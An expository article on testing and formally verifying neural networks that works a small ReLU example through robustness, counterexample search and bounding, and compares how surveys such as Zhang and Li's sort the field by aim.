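# Testing and verifying neural networks for robustness, failure resilience, test completeness and explanation

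## What it means to test or verify a neural network

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers whose internal constants a computer has fitted to examples. Testing a network means running it on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. Verifying it means proving that a stated property holds for every input in some set, or finding an input for which the property fails. Both practices are older than their use on neural networks. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) traces program proofs to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, who proved a small result about each instruction in a routine for computing factorials, then combined those results to prove the whole routine correct.

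Engineers have since applied both practices to networks that drive cars, advise aircraft or read medical images. They may want to show that a network tolerates disturbed inputs, that it keeps working despite faults in the machine running it, or that a set of tests is thorough enough. They may also want to explain why the network produces its outputs.

### Layers, weights and scores

A network arranges its units, or neurons, in layers. The input layer holds the input numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings. Each unit in a later layer multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. A unit with incoming values v1, v2, …, weights w1, w2, … and bias b therefore computes u = b + w1·v1 + w2·v2 + …. A unit in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) then applies an activation function to u. A very common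 one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Without activation functions, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

In a classification network, the output layer usually has one unit per possible label, and the network's answer is the label whose unit has the largest value. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), which reviews 202 papers, uses this definition.

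Training sets a neural network's weights. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) divides the data used into training data, which teach the network its task; validation data, which developers use to tune the learning algorithm's settings; and test data, which they use to check the finished model. If training ends before the network goes into service, the weights stay fixed and the same input always gives the same output. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, note that this determinism makes proofs in advance possible; a network that keeps learning in operation needs checks at run time.

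A network small enough to work by hand will serve as the running example. Its two inputs, x1 and x2, each lie between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output score:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 − h2 − 0.5

The network answers A if y is above 0 and B otherwise. This is the largest-score rule with y as the score for A and a constant 0 as the score for B. The network is supposed to answer A exactly when x1 is at least x2.

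At the point a = (0.9, 0.3), the first hidden unit receives 1.8 − 0.3, so h1 = 1.5. The second receives 0.3 − 0.9, which is negative, so h2 = 0. The score is y = 1.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.0, and the answer is A. At the point b = (0.2, 0.8), the first unit receives 0.4 − 0.8, so h1 = 0, and the second gives h2 = 0.6. The score is y = 0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1, and the answer is B. Both answers agree with the rule.

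### Properties and counterexamples

A property consists of a precondition, which specifies a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which the outputs for all those inputs must meet. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) states the verification problem as follows: given a network N, an input region φ and a condition ψ on outputs, prove that ψ(N(x)) is true for every x in φ, or provide a counterexample, which is an input in φ whose output violates ψ.

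The property that y never exceeds 1.5 holds for every input in the unit square. Since 2·x1 − x2 is at most 2, h1 is at most 2, and h2 is never negative, so y is at most 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The property that y never falls below −1 is false, because y = −1.1 at point b, although the network's answer there is still right. A counterexample shows that the network violates the stated property, but whether it also reveals a fault worth repairing depends on why someone wanted that property.

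The same two properties show the limits of testing. Someone who ran the network only at a would have seen both bounds hold there and might have believed both. The one-line inequality proves the bound of 1.5 for infinitely many inputs, which no number of passing runs could do.

One can also treat the search for a counterexample as a minimisation, as in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023). The quantity to minimise is negative exactly where the property fails, so the property holds if and only if the minimum is not negative. For the property "y is at least −1", the quantity is y + 1. It equals −0.1 at b, and its minimum is −0.5, at the corner (0, 1). That corner is the most-violating counterexample, which an optimal verifier would return.

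Properties of real systems have much the same form but involve more inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of a prototype network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In Albarghouthi's account, one property requires the network's score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when an intruder is far away (at least 55,947 feet) and slow while the aircraft itself is fast. The system chooses the action with the lowest score, so the property limits the score for doing nothing but doesn't guarantee that the network will choose it. Writing such a condition takes an expert in collision avoidance, and even the expert may miss cases.

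Other properties compare two runs of one network. If applicant A earns more than applicant B and nothing else differs, a lender may want A's loan approved whenever B's is. Seshia, Desai and colleagues use this example to illustrate monotonicity in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*. The example network is monotone in x1 because raising x1 with x2 held fixed can only raise h1 and lower h2, so y never drops. Tools have been slow to support such comparisons. The annual competition for verification tools began in 2020, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that its old file format could not express properties that involve several applications of one network. The 2026 edition introduced a format that can express them, along with a set of monotonicity problems on the ACAS Xu networks.

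### Why there is no line-by-line specification

Somebody wrote each line of an ordinary program for a purpose, and a tester can check a function against a description of what it should do, but a trained weight has no such purpose or description. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the source of the decision logic, which a training procedure extracts from data. The resulting behaviour belongs to the network as a whole, so it is hard to split the system into units and test each alone. A wrong answer may come from the data, the learning program, or the underlying software library.

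The overall task usually lacks a specification too. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) illustrates the problem with a module that distinguishes humans from other objects in front of a vehicle. Albarghouthi argues that people use deep learning for such tasks because they cannot define them mathematically, so full correctness in Turing's sense is out of reach. Seshia and colleagues take nearly the same view of perception, but they add that the system around the network often does have a precise specification. For example, an emergency braking system should keep a minimum distance from obstacles whenever the car is moving. From such a requirement they have derived constraints on the network's inputs, which guide the search for counterexamples but are not a specification for the network itself.

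Testing requires an oracle, meaning a way to decide whether the output on a test is right. A conventional test case pairs an input with an expected output, but *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) argues that learned systems have no expected outputs defined in advance. Part of its argument is that outputs change over time, which does not apply to a network with fixed weights, but the rest holds. In practice, human labels supply the expected outputs, so the data become the oracle, and Seca (2021) warns in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that data do not always represent the problem correctly.

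When the correct label is unknown, a tester can run several systems built for the same task and treat disagreement as a sign of error, although systems built separately can share a mistake. Another option is the oracle that Huang and colleagues define, under which the network should give a test input the same label as a correctly labelled input within a chosen distance of it. This is sound only where the correct label does not change over that distance. Under the example's rule, (0.50, 0.49) should be A and (0.49, 0.50) should be B, though they differ by only 0.01 in each coordinate. The rule gives the correct label for every input, so a tester can see where the oracle is wrong, but no such rule is available for checking an object-recognition network.

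Most networks can be given only a partial specification. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) describes partial specifications as necessary conditions for a system to be correct. Such conditions can be very weak. For example, a network whose score is always −0.5 respects both bounds discussed above and is monotone in x1, even though it answers B to every input.

Writing better conditions takes expertise, and some researchers have tried to automate it. *AutoSpec* (2024) derives specifications from data and reports that they outperform expert-written ones in four domains, though these specifications can repeat errors in the data. Some researchers, including Albarghouthi, think specification is harder than verification, and the constant network illustrates why.

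### Kinds of guarantee

Huang and colleagues use "verification" only for techniques that give a provable guarantee, and they list four kinds: Boolean, approximate, anytime approximate and statistical. Later in their survey, they use the terms deterministic, one-sided, converging and statistical for much the same division.

A Boolean guarantee establishes either that the property holds or that a counterexample exists. The answers for the bounds of 1.5 and −1 above were of this kind.

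An approximate guarantee relies on either an over-approximation or an under-approximation of the scores a network can produce. An over-approximation contains every score the network can produce and possibly some that it cannot. For the example network, h1 lies between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1.5 and 1.5. This range is enough to prove that y never exceeds 2, but not to determine whether y ever exceeds 1.2. An under-approximation contains only scores that the network certainly reaches. Running the network on a and b shows that y reaches 1.0 and −1.1.

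An anytime approximate guarantee maintains both an inner and an outer estimate and tightens them for as long as the computation runs. In the example, running the network on the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives scores of 1.5 and −1.5. The inner range now equals the outer one, so the exact range of y is known. Stopping earlier would still have given a valid enclosure.

When a proof is too hard to obtain, a tester can make a statistical claim with an error bound. Suppose a tester draws 300 inputs uniformly at random from the square and none of them breaks the property "y is at most 1.4". The tester can then state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs break it, since a larger share would probably have shown up in the sample. That statement would be true, but the property is still false because it fails in a thin triangle at the corner (1, 0), which covers 0.25% of the square's area.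 A sample of 300 inputs misses this triangle about 47% of the time. The 1% bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from, so it is not useful for inputs in service if they cluster near that corner.

A complete verifier always gives a Boolean answer if it has enough time. Complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks, but they can be slow. Once we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is a linear formula and easy to analyse, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. The example has at most four. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the general problem is decidable and NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

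Tools therefore need a third possible answer, "unknown". In the VNN-COMP competition, each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The 2026 problems ranged from networks with a few hundred parameters or fewer to an image classifier with 138 million, but a network's inclusion does not mean that any tool proved or disproved its properties.

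Even a yes-or-no verification result can be uncertain in borderline cases, because proofs usually assume exact real numbers whereas computers round. In earlier editions of the competition, the organisers accepted counterexamples that satisfied the conditions only within a tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" a slightly loosened version of it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, a claimed counterexample has to meet the input condition exactly, and the organisers recompute its output in one fixed software environment. If the output meets the violation condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. Results very close to the boundary can still differ between machines.

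Some "holds" results in the competition are not backed by a proof. SobolBox, one of the thirteen tools, samples the network, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the extremes it found do not violate it. Its developer calls such results high-confidence but unsound. For example, checking only a and b would suggest that y never exceeds 1.2, but y is 1.5 at the corner (1, 0). Another entrant, NNV, includes a method that scales to larger networks but offers only probabilistic guarantees.

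Testing does not provide provable guarantees, but it can handle networks that formal verification cannot. Huang and colleagues see test results as support for an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. How strongly a passed test supports that argument depends on what the argument claims.

### Four questions for one small network

The example network has passed both of its tests, but an engineer could still ask four questions about it, which match four of the aims that Zhang and Li found in the research. Does the network's answer change if the inputs at a or b shift a little? Does it change if a memory fault corrupts one of the weights, say the 2 in the first hidden unit? Are a and b, one test for each answer, enough testing for this network? Why does the network classify a as A?

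## How surveys have sorted the methods by purpose

An engineer could start on all four questions by running the example network. Running it on inputs near the point a tests whether small shifts change the answer, and running it on a itself after altering a weight tests whether a memory fault changes the answer. Recording which hidden units activate during each run shows how much of the network the tests have used. Varying x1 and x2 one at a time gives a hint of why the answer is A. A survey that sorts methods by technique puts these four activities together, while one that sorts by purpose puts each activity with the proofs and other methods that address the same question.

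### Early surveys: techniques and project stages

Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, looked at methods for certifying networks in settings such as NASA's adaptive flight controllers and nuclear reactor controllers. They argued that the usual practice of training a network and testing it on similar data was not reliable enough for such systems, and that no alternative had yet become dominant. According to Zhang and Li, Taylor and colleagues sorted the methods into five groups: automated testing (including generating test data), run-time monitoring (checking a system while it operates), formal methods (which supply mathematical proofs), cross validation (assessing a model on data held back from its training) and visualization.

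Engineers who certified ordinary software already knew most of these groups, which was useful because Taylor and colleagues wanted to assess how compatible the new methods were with traditional ones. But a group such as formal methods contains proofs about quite different things, so a reader who knows only that someone applied a formal method to a network knows little about what the proof guarantees.

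A NASA report from the year before, Mackall, Nelson and Schumman's *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (2002), sorted the methods by project stage instead. It dealt with a flight control system whose networks help an aircraft compensate for failures such as a stuck rudder. It covered the verification of contracts, process, requirements, design, code, integration and documentation, and then validation. The report uses "verification" to mean building the product right, which is much broader than proof.

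This arrangement lets a project manager see what to do and when, but it splits material on a single question across several places. For example, Mackall and colleagues list a check that nothing alters the trained weights while they are loaded into the aircraft's system. This check bears directly on the question about a corrupted weight, but it appears under requirements. Failure analysis is under validation testing, and "robustness in the face of failures" is in a list of metrics with learning time and accuracy.

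### Zhang and Li's five themes

Zhang and Li sorted the methods by aim. They argued that many traditional techniques no longer work well on neural networks, so researchers should develop new ones without being limited by the old categories. This is a fair objection to the 2003 list, although a longer list of techniques would also have met it. A better argument for sorting by aim is that results are comparable only if they address the same question. One verifier could prove both that the example network gives the answer A everywhere close to point a and that its score never exceeds 1.5, but an engineer worried about noisy sensors needs the first proof and has little use for the second.

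Zhang and Li conducted a systematic review, selecting papers under a protocol fixed beforehand. They searched six digital libraries for work published between January 2011 and November 2018 and found 950 papers after removing duplicates. Screening titles and keywords reduced these to 254, abstracts to 105, and introductions and conclusions to 27. They then added 56 papers from the references in the selected papers, bringing the total to 83. Of these, 68 had appeared since 2016 and 25 were preprints. Zhang and Li published the journal version in 2020.

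Two thirds of the review's papers came from reference lists rather than the search. The search terms combined phrases such as "self-driving car" and "cyber-physical system" with "safety", and included neither "robustness" nor "interpretability". Of the 83 selected papers, 59 were not about any particular application. The review probably reflects what researchers on safety-critical systems were citing in 2018, but it is a poor guide to how much work each aim attracted overall.

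Four of the 83 papers offered only high-level ideas. Zhang and Li coded the other 79 and grouped the codes into five themes. Some papers contained more than one theme, but for simplicity they assigned each paper to one theme based on its main contribution.

| Theme | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Helping a network cope with erroneous inputs, whether deliberately misleading or simply wrong | 17 |
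| Failure resilience | Making the system more tolerant of hardware and software failures | 11 |
| Test completeness | Ensuring good coverage when testing a network | 7 |
| Safety properties | Showing that the system has desired properties, such as staying within a safe region | 13 |
| Interpretability | Helping people understand how a network produces outputs from inputs | 31 |

The definition of robustness is broader than the research grouped under it. All four of its sub-themes concern adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to mislead a network, and none is devoted to inputs that are wrong by accident. Seven papers are about the properties and effects of adversarial examples, six are about detecting them, two are about reducing their effect, and two are about using them to make networks more robust.

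Under test completeness, coverage can mean that the tests include all the situations in which people will use the system (black-box testing) or that they exercise every neuron (white-box testing). The theme also includes metamorphic testing, which checks how the output responds to a known change in the input.

The themes also describe different things. Robustness, resilience and safety are qualities of a network or of the system around it. Completeness is a quality of a test set, and interpretability depends partly on the person trying to understand the network. A single study can easily contribute to two or three of these themes, so they are not mutually exclusive.

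### Papers that fit more than one theme

*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy and colleagues, was the first paper to describe adversarial examples. Zhang and Li, however, list it under interpretability, among studies of how a network reaches a specific decision, so someone who read only the papers listed under robustness would miss it. The paper contains findings on both subjects. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning resides in the whole space of activations and not in individual neurons, which is a claim about interpretation. They also found that one small perturbation could make several differently trained networks give wrong answers, which is a claim about robustness.

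Zhang and Li place methods for proving robustness in two categories, safety properties and robustness. Under safety properties, they list a method that divides the region around an image into finitely many cases and searches them all for misclassifications, and another that translates networks with binary weights into Boolean formulas and checks their robustness to adversarial perturbations. Under robustness, they list DeepSafe, which groups inputs into regions that look safe and then tries to verify each region, and a game-based method whose paper has "provable guarantees" in its title. All four methods aim to show that small changes to an input do not change its label.

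Zhang and Li's safety theme probably overlaps with robustness because they describe it mainly through formal verification, which is a technique, although their themes are meant to divide the field by aim. Recent work on verification doesn't separate safety from robustness either. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces adversarial robustness as perhaps the most famous example of a safety property, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes local robustness (robustness around one given input) as the most studied property.

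Properties could still usefully be classified by where they come from. An engineer can state a local robustness property from a correctly labelled input and a distance, without knowing much about the task, whereas the ACAS Xu property needed an expert in collision avoidance. Under this rule, all four methods above would count as robustness methods. Proof would then be one way of pursuing whichever aim the property serves, rather than an aim of its own.

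DeepXplore fits more than one purpose. It introduced neuron coverage, a measure of how many neurons a test set activates, and it looks for inputs on which several similar networks disagree. Zhang and Li list it under test completeness, but it gives users a collection of inputs that a network handles wrongly, much as an adversarial attack does. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, explain how both descriptions can be right. A coverage criterion measures how thorough a test set is and also gives a search program feedback about where to look next. The search rests on the assumption that inputs which increase coverage are more likely to expose errors.

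Two other papers in the completeness theme focus even more on finding failures. One presents DLFuzz, which generates adversarial inputs while trying to maximise neuron coverage. The other speeds up the search for counterexamples by using patterns from an unrelated network, though Zhang and Li themselves note that it does not guarantee completeness.

Failure resilience has a similar problem, because "failure" can mean a fault in the machine or a wrong answer from the network. Most papers in the theme deal with machine faults, such as errors caused by radiation. But Zhang and Li also include a method by Daftry and colleagues in which a robot uses features learned by its own controller to predict when that controller will fail, then decides whether to carry out or discard an action. Another method spots an object detector's mistakes from inconsistencies between successive frames or between two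 cameras. In both cases, the hardware and software may be working perfectly when the failure occurs.

Both of these are run-time monitors, which the 2003 scheme would have grouped together. Zhang and Li divide such monitors among three themes, placing a small network that detects adversarial inputs under robustness, Daftry's failure predictor under resilience, and a monitor that detects when a system violates its required conditions under safety properties. The older scheme would be more convenient for an engineer comparing monitors.

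A broken camera is hard to classify because it is a hardware failure that reaches the network as an erroneous input, so it meets the definitions of both resilience and robustness. Zhang and Li's comparison with ISO/PAS 21448, a 2019 document on the safety of automated driving functions, doesn't resolve this overlap. They match the document's analysis of sensors' known limitations with failure resilience, even though their definition of robustness includes erroneous input data that no one has tampered with.

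None of this changes the counts much. Moving the paper by Szegedy and colleagues and the two proof methods from the safety theme to robustness would leave robustness with 20 papers, safety properties with 11 and interpretability with 30. Interpretability would still be the largest theme by 10 papers, which raises the question of whether its papers belong in a review of testing and verification.

### Whether explaining a network counts as testing it

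Two of the best-known methods in the interpretability theme are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). LIME explains a network's prediction for one input by using a simpler model that approximates the network around that input. SHAP unifies six earlier methods for measuring how important each feature was to a prediction.

LIME and SHAP are not testing methods in the usual sense. LIME runs the network on many variations of an input, as a tester might, but it fits a simpler model to the outputs without checking whether they are right. It therefore needs no oracle and cannot detect failures. It also proves nothing about a set of inputs. The fitted model may describe the network poorly, since LIME assumes that the boundary between labels is roughly straight near the input, and Zhang and Li point out that this is untrue of most complex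 networks. Their criteria required papers to be aimed at testing or verification approaches, which LIME and SHAP satisfy only on a generous reading.

An explanation can be part of a test if someone has an expectation to compare it with. Ross and colleagues want a network to be right for the right reasons, so their method identifies incorrect explanations for particular inputs and guides the network towards different ones. Explanation can also draw on proof. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) combines the two in its title, and it cites the verifier Reluplex and work on how fragile interpretations of networks can be.

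The apparent shape of the field depends heavily on which methods a survey counts. In Zhang and Li's review, 31 of 79 papers, or 39%, concern interpretability. A different group, led by Jie Zhang, collected 144 papers on machine learning testing up to 2019 and found that 93 centred on correctness and robustness, while only a few tested interpretability, privacy or efficiency. The two reviews covered nearly the same period, but Jie Zhang's group left out work that did not use testing techniques, whereas Zhang and Li counted methods that produce explanations whether or not anyone tested them.

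Even within the theme, the divisions are unreliable. Zhang and Li split it into explaining single decisions, explaining a network's internal logic, and visualizing its layers. They list LIME under visualization in their summary table but discuss it as a way to explain single decisions. At least nine of the 31 papers appear under different headings in the table and the discussion. Zhang and Li say the sub-themes can overlap, and the total of 31 is unaffected, but the table's counts of 19, 6 and 6 for the three sub-themes are a poor guide to how the papers divide.

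### Comparing the themes with a safety standard

Zhang and Li also examined how far this research would help developers satisfy IEC 61508-3, the software part of an international standard on functional safety. The standard did not recommend AI techniques, so developers could not use it directly to verify a network. Zhang and Li judged that its main testing and verification activities still made sense for networks, although most would need new techniques.

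They matched the papers with nine properties across four phases of development: designing the software's architecture, testing and integrating modules, integrating software with programmable electronics, and verifying the software. A paper could appear more than once here. For example, a paper by Carlini and Wagner on adversarial attacks counts towards both the completeness and the correctness of module testing.

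This mapping groups the papers differently from the five themes. Ten robustness papers are placed in the design phase, under freedom from intrinsic design faults, because vulnerability to small perturbations is considered a flaw in the network itself. Other robustness papers come under module testing. All 31 interpretability papers come under understandability, although Zhang and Li doubt that explanations of single decisions help much in assuring safety. Five papers address fault tolerance. Only one paper addresses whether a design meets its safety requirements correctly, and none addresses whether a design covers all of them.

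Three papers fall under repeatability, which here means getting consistent results when testing is repeated. All three propose generating tests automatically, on the grounds that testing a complex network by hand is nearly infeasible. Automation may make tests easier to repeat, but Zhang and Li warn that the generated tests may be biased or miss real situations.

No paper in the review deals with common cause failure, in which one event makes two or more modules fail together. Safety engineers often rely on redundancy. If one of three independent controllers fails, the others can take over, but this helps little if all three fail for the same reason. Networks with similar architectures may be especially prone to such failures. DeepXplore has the same weakness as a testing method because it relies on disagreement between networks, and a faulty sensor that misleads them all in the same way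 produces none.

Zero may slightly understate the work on common cause failures. The resilience theme includes a study that builds networks from different training data, parameters and classification methods to make them less likely to fail together. Zhang and Li count this as fault tolerance. The approach might well reduce shared mistakes, but it would not help if every network depended on the same broken sensor. Common cause failures also fit awkwardly into a division by aim, because unexpected input data and hardware abnormalities can both trigger them but belong to different themes.

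Zhang and Li also found no paper on precisely defined testing configurations, and they list this as a gap in the research. But they say elsewhere that this property is about the precision of testing procedures, which was outside the scope of the papers they selected. If so, they found none largely because of how they chose the papers.

### Other ways to divide the field

Huang and colleagues define trustworthiness as certification plus explanation, following practice in the car and aircraft industries. Certification takes place before a product is released, when the manufacturer has to show an authority, such as the European Aviation Safety Agency, that the product behaves correctly. Explanation may be needed at any time in the product's life, for example in a user manual that describes expected behaviour or in an investigation of unexpected behaviour.

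Under this scheme, verification and testing both serve certification. Huang and colleagues also review adversarial attacks and defences for the insights they offer, but don't count them towards certification because they provide no clear evidence of assurance. The division shows that a proof completed before release and an investigation after an accident have different audiences. It also gives explanation a purpose whether or not LIME is a form of testing.

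Certification is a very broad category that includes both proofs of robustness and measurements of neuron coverage. The four aspects covered in the survey by Huang and colleagues do not include faults in the machine that runs the network. The boundary between certification and explanation is also less firm than the equation suggests, because the survey includes the interpretability of individual decisions in its chapter on safety problems and properties.

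Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of exclusive categories by describing each paper in several ways. They consider the property being tested (such as correctness or fairness), the component where the fault may lie (the data, the learning program or the software framework) and the testing workflow (from generating inputs to evaluating the tests). They discuss a paper under each heading that applies. DeepXplore, which would fit poorly under any single heading, can therefore appear both as a way to generate tests and as a way to evaluate them.

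In this arrangement, robustness and interpretability remain aims, but test completeness, another of Zhang and Li's themes, becomes a step in the workflow that can serve any aim. That seems right, since a complete test set is useful only as a means to other aims. Including components also makes it easier to see faults in the data and the software libraries, which the other schemes mostly obscure.

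Zhang and colleagues leave out verification and hardware, so a reader would learn little from their survey about proofs or memory faults. They also define robustness unusually broadly, as how much a system's correctness drops when something perturbs any of its components, including the learning program and the framework. They would therefore treat a corrupted software library as a robustness problem, whereas Zhang and Li would treat it as a failure resilience problem. Anyone comparing robustness results from the two literatures has to check which definition each study uses.

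Some later surveys cover one aim in much more detail. Guo and colleagues selected 89 papers on coverage-guided testing alone, more than Zhang and Li had for all five themes together. They group the work by how researchers use coverage: to analyse how thorough a test set is, to generate new inputs, or to choose which inputs are worth labelling. Zhang and Li have no theme for the last of these uses. Guo and colleagues treat robustness and fairness as possible objectives of testing, and they list the correlation between coverage and such objectives as an open problem. Solving it requires evidence about the objectives themselves, not just about coverage.

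Surveys of robustness have grouped proofs and tests under one aim. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, review robustness from the perspective of formal verification, and so combine what Zhang and Li had divided between two themes. *A survey of neural network robustness assessment in image recognition* covers both techniques but pairs verification with deliberate attacks and testing with random corruption of data. This pairing reflects how researchers have tended to work, but it isn't logically necessary. A proof that every input within some distance of an image gets the same label covers random noise within that distance as well as deliberate attacks.

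## Assuring robustness to changed inputs

The engineer's first question was whether the example network's answer changes if the inputs at a or b shift a little. "A little" is too vague for a proof, so the tester first has to choose how far the inputs may shift and how to measure the shift.

### Local robustness

A network N is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if it gives every input within ε of x the same label as x. In symbols, N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ is the measure of distance the tester has chosen. A common choice is the maximum norm, the largest change in any single input number. For an image, ε = 2/255 under this norm allows every pixel value to change at once, each by up to 2 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

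With two inputs, the points within ε of the point a form a square around it. For ε = 0.2, x1 is at least 0.7 and x2 is at most 0.5. The first hidden unit therefore receives at least 2·0.7 − 0.5 = 0.9. The second receives at most 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so h2 = 0. The score y is at least 0.9 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the network outputs A for every point in the square.

The exact limit is also easy to find here, because raising x1 never lowers y and raising x2 never raises it. The lowest score is therefore always at the corner (0.9 − ε, 0.3 + ε). As long as ε is at most 0.3, h2 is 0 at that corner and y = 1 − 3ε. Beyond 0.3, h2 is positive and y = 1.6 − 5ε, which reaches 0 at ε = 0.32, so answer A holds for every ε below 0.32.

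For ε = 0.31, the corner is (0.59, 0.61), where y = 0.57 − 0.02 − 0.5 = 0.05. The network answers A, but the correct answer under the rule is B because x1 is smaller than x2. For any ε between 0.3 and 0.32, the square around a crosses the line x1 = x2, so proving local robustness also proves that the network mislabels some inputs. People who verify image classifiers have no such rule, so they have to pick an ε small enough that the image's content surely stays the same.

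### Accuracy, natural corruption and safety properties

Accuracy is the share of inputs that get the right label. The example network's accuracy is 100% on its two test inputs, a and b, but about 90% over the whole unit square. For example, it mislabels (0.2, 0.1) as B instead of A, and the label stays B for any shift up to 0.06. The constant network, which labels every input B, is robust at every point and every distance, and it labels half of the inputs correctly.

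Researchers often combine the two measures into certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers, each trained to be robust at a particular ε. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a wide network trained for ε = 2/255 had an accuracy of 85.37% and a certified accuracy of 60.28%. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 14.33% of the images, so the true share of correct and robust images is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The same design trained for ε = 8/255 had an accuracy of 57.74% and a certified accuracy of 34.60%. Training for robustness over a larger distance seems to have lowered ordinary accuracy a lot.

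*A survey of neural network robustness assessment in image recognition* distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberately crafted inputs, from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as blur, snow, altered brightness or a distorted signal. It takes the distinction from a German standard, DIN SPEC 92001-2. Corruption can move an input far without changing its correct label. Suppose fading multiplies both inputs of the example network by 0.3. The point a becomes (0.27, 0.09), which should still be A, but the score is 0.54 − 0.09 − 0.5 = −0.05, so the network classifies it as B. The faded point is 0.63 away from a, so no proof of local robustness at a could cover it.

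A verifier can check robustness to corruption if someone describes the corruption as a set of inputs. One benchmark in the VNN-COMP competition attaches a classifier of handwritten digits to a second network that generates sheared versions of an image. The verifier then checks a region of shears, but the result applies to real shearing only to the extent that the second network imitates it accurately. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, covers slight movements and rotations of a robot's camera. Three tools settled 99 of its 100 problems in 2026, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. The 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard for AI quality, sets the far broader goal that a system should maintain its performance "under any circumstances".

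The ACAS Xu property about distant, slow intruders isn't a local robustness property, because its region doesn't surround a test input and its postcondition limits a score instead of comparing labels. A network could keep the same advisory around every recorded encounter and still violate such a property, for example if the advisory was wrong to begin with. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check both kinds of property. The same solver can also help explain a prediction if a query holds some inputs fixed and lets the others vary.

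In VNN-COMP, the ACAS Xu benchmark has 45 networks with five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden units each. The organisers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The property holds in 139 of these and fails in 47. The networks did worse on the 50 new monotonicity problems, where four tools found a counterexample to every one.

### Searching for a counterexample

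The check that needs the least computation is a search for an input that violates the property. Most searches follow the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes as each input changes. At a, the first hidden unit is on and the second is off, so y = 2·x1 − x2 − 0.5 and the rates are 2 and −1. To lower the score, the search lowers x1 and raises x2 as far as ε allows. With ε = 0.35, this single step leads to (0.55, 0.65), where y = 0.45 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.15. The network outputs B there, so this point is a counterexample.

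The slope of a larger network's output changes more often as the input changes, so one gradient step is seldom enough to find a change that causes an error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. If a step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. It usually repeats the search from several random starting points.

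Restarting a gradient search from different points helps because the gradient can be 0 where the search starts. At (0, 0), both hidden units of the example network receive 0, and common software sets the gradient of a ReLU to 0 there. A search that starts at (0, 0) would therefore never move. But at (0.3, 0) the score is 0.6 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the answer changes from B to A. A gradient search that finds no failure shows only that the inputs it tried were not failures.

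A successful attack gives an upper limit on the smallest harmful change, and a proof gives a lower limit. For input a, the true value of 0.32 lies between the proof at 0.2 and the attack at 0.35. An attack that fails at 0.31 does not raise the lower limit, even though no counterexample exists at that distance.

The 2026 competition gives a rough measure of how many counterexamples simple searches miss. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then tries a few quick bounds without splitting into cases. On the regular benchmarks it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of the 1,182 found by the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. However, 662 of each tool's counterexamples came from one benchmark of very small networks. On the others, SuperSimple found 345 and α,β-CROWN found 520, so SuperSimple found about two thirds as many. It solved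 nothing on some benchmarks, perhaps because it couldn't handle their networks, so part of the shortfall may have little to do with PGD.

SoundnessBench is a harder test of search, because its designers deliberately included counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. The winner found 45 of them and SuperSimple found none. Counterexamples in ordinary networks may be easier to find, but a tester who has run only PGD can't tell whether a network has some that PGD missed.

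### Bounding every input at once

A verifier has to account for inputs that were never tested. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, carries a lower and an upper limit for each unit through the layers. For a positive weight, the unit's upper limit uses the upper limit of the incoming value, and for a negative weight it uses the lower one. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0. The calculation for ε = 0.2 used this method.

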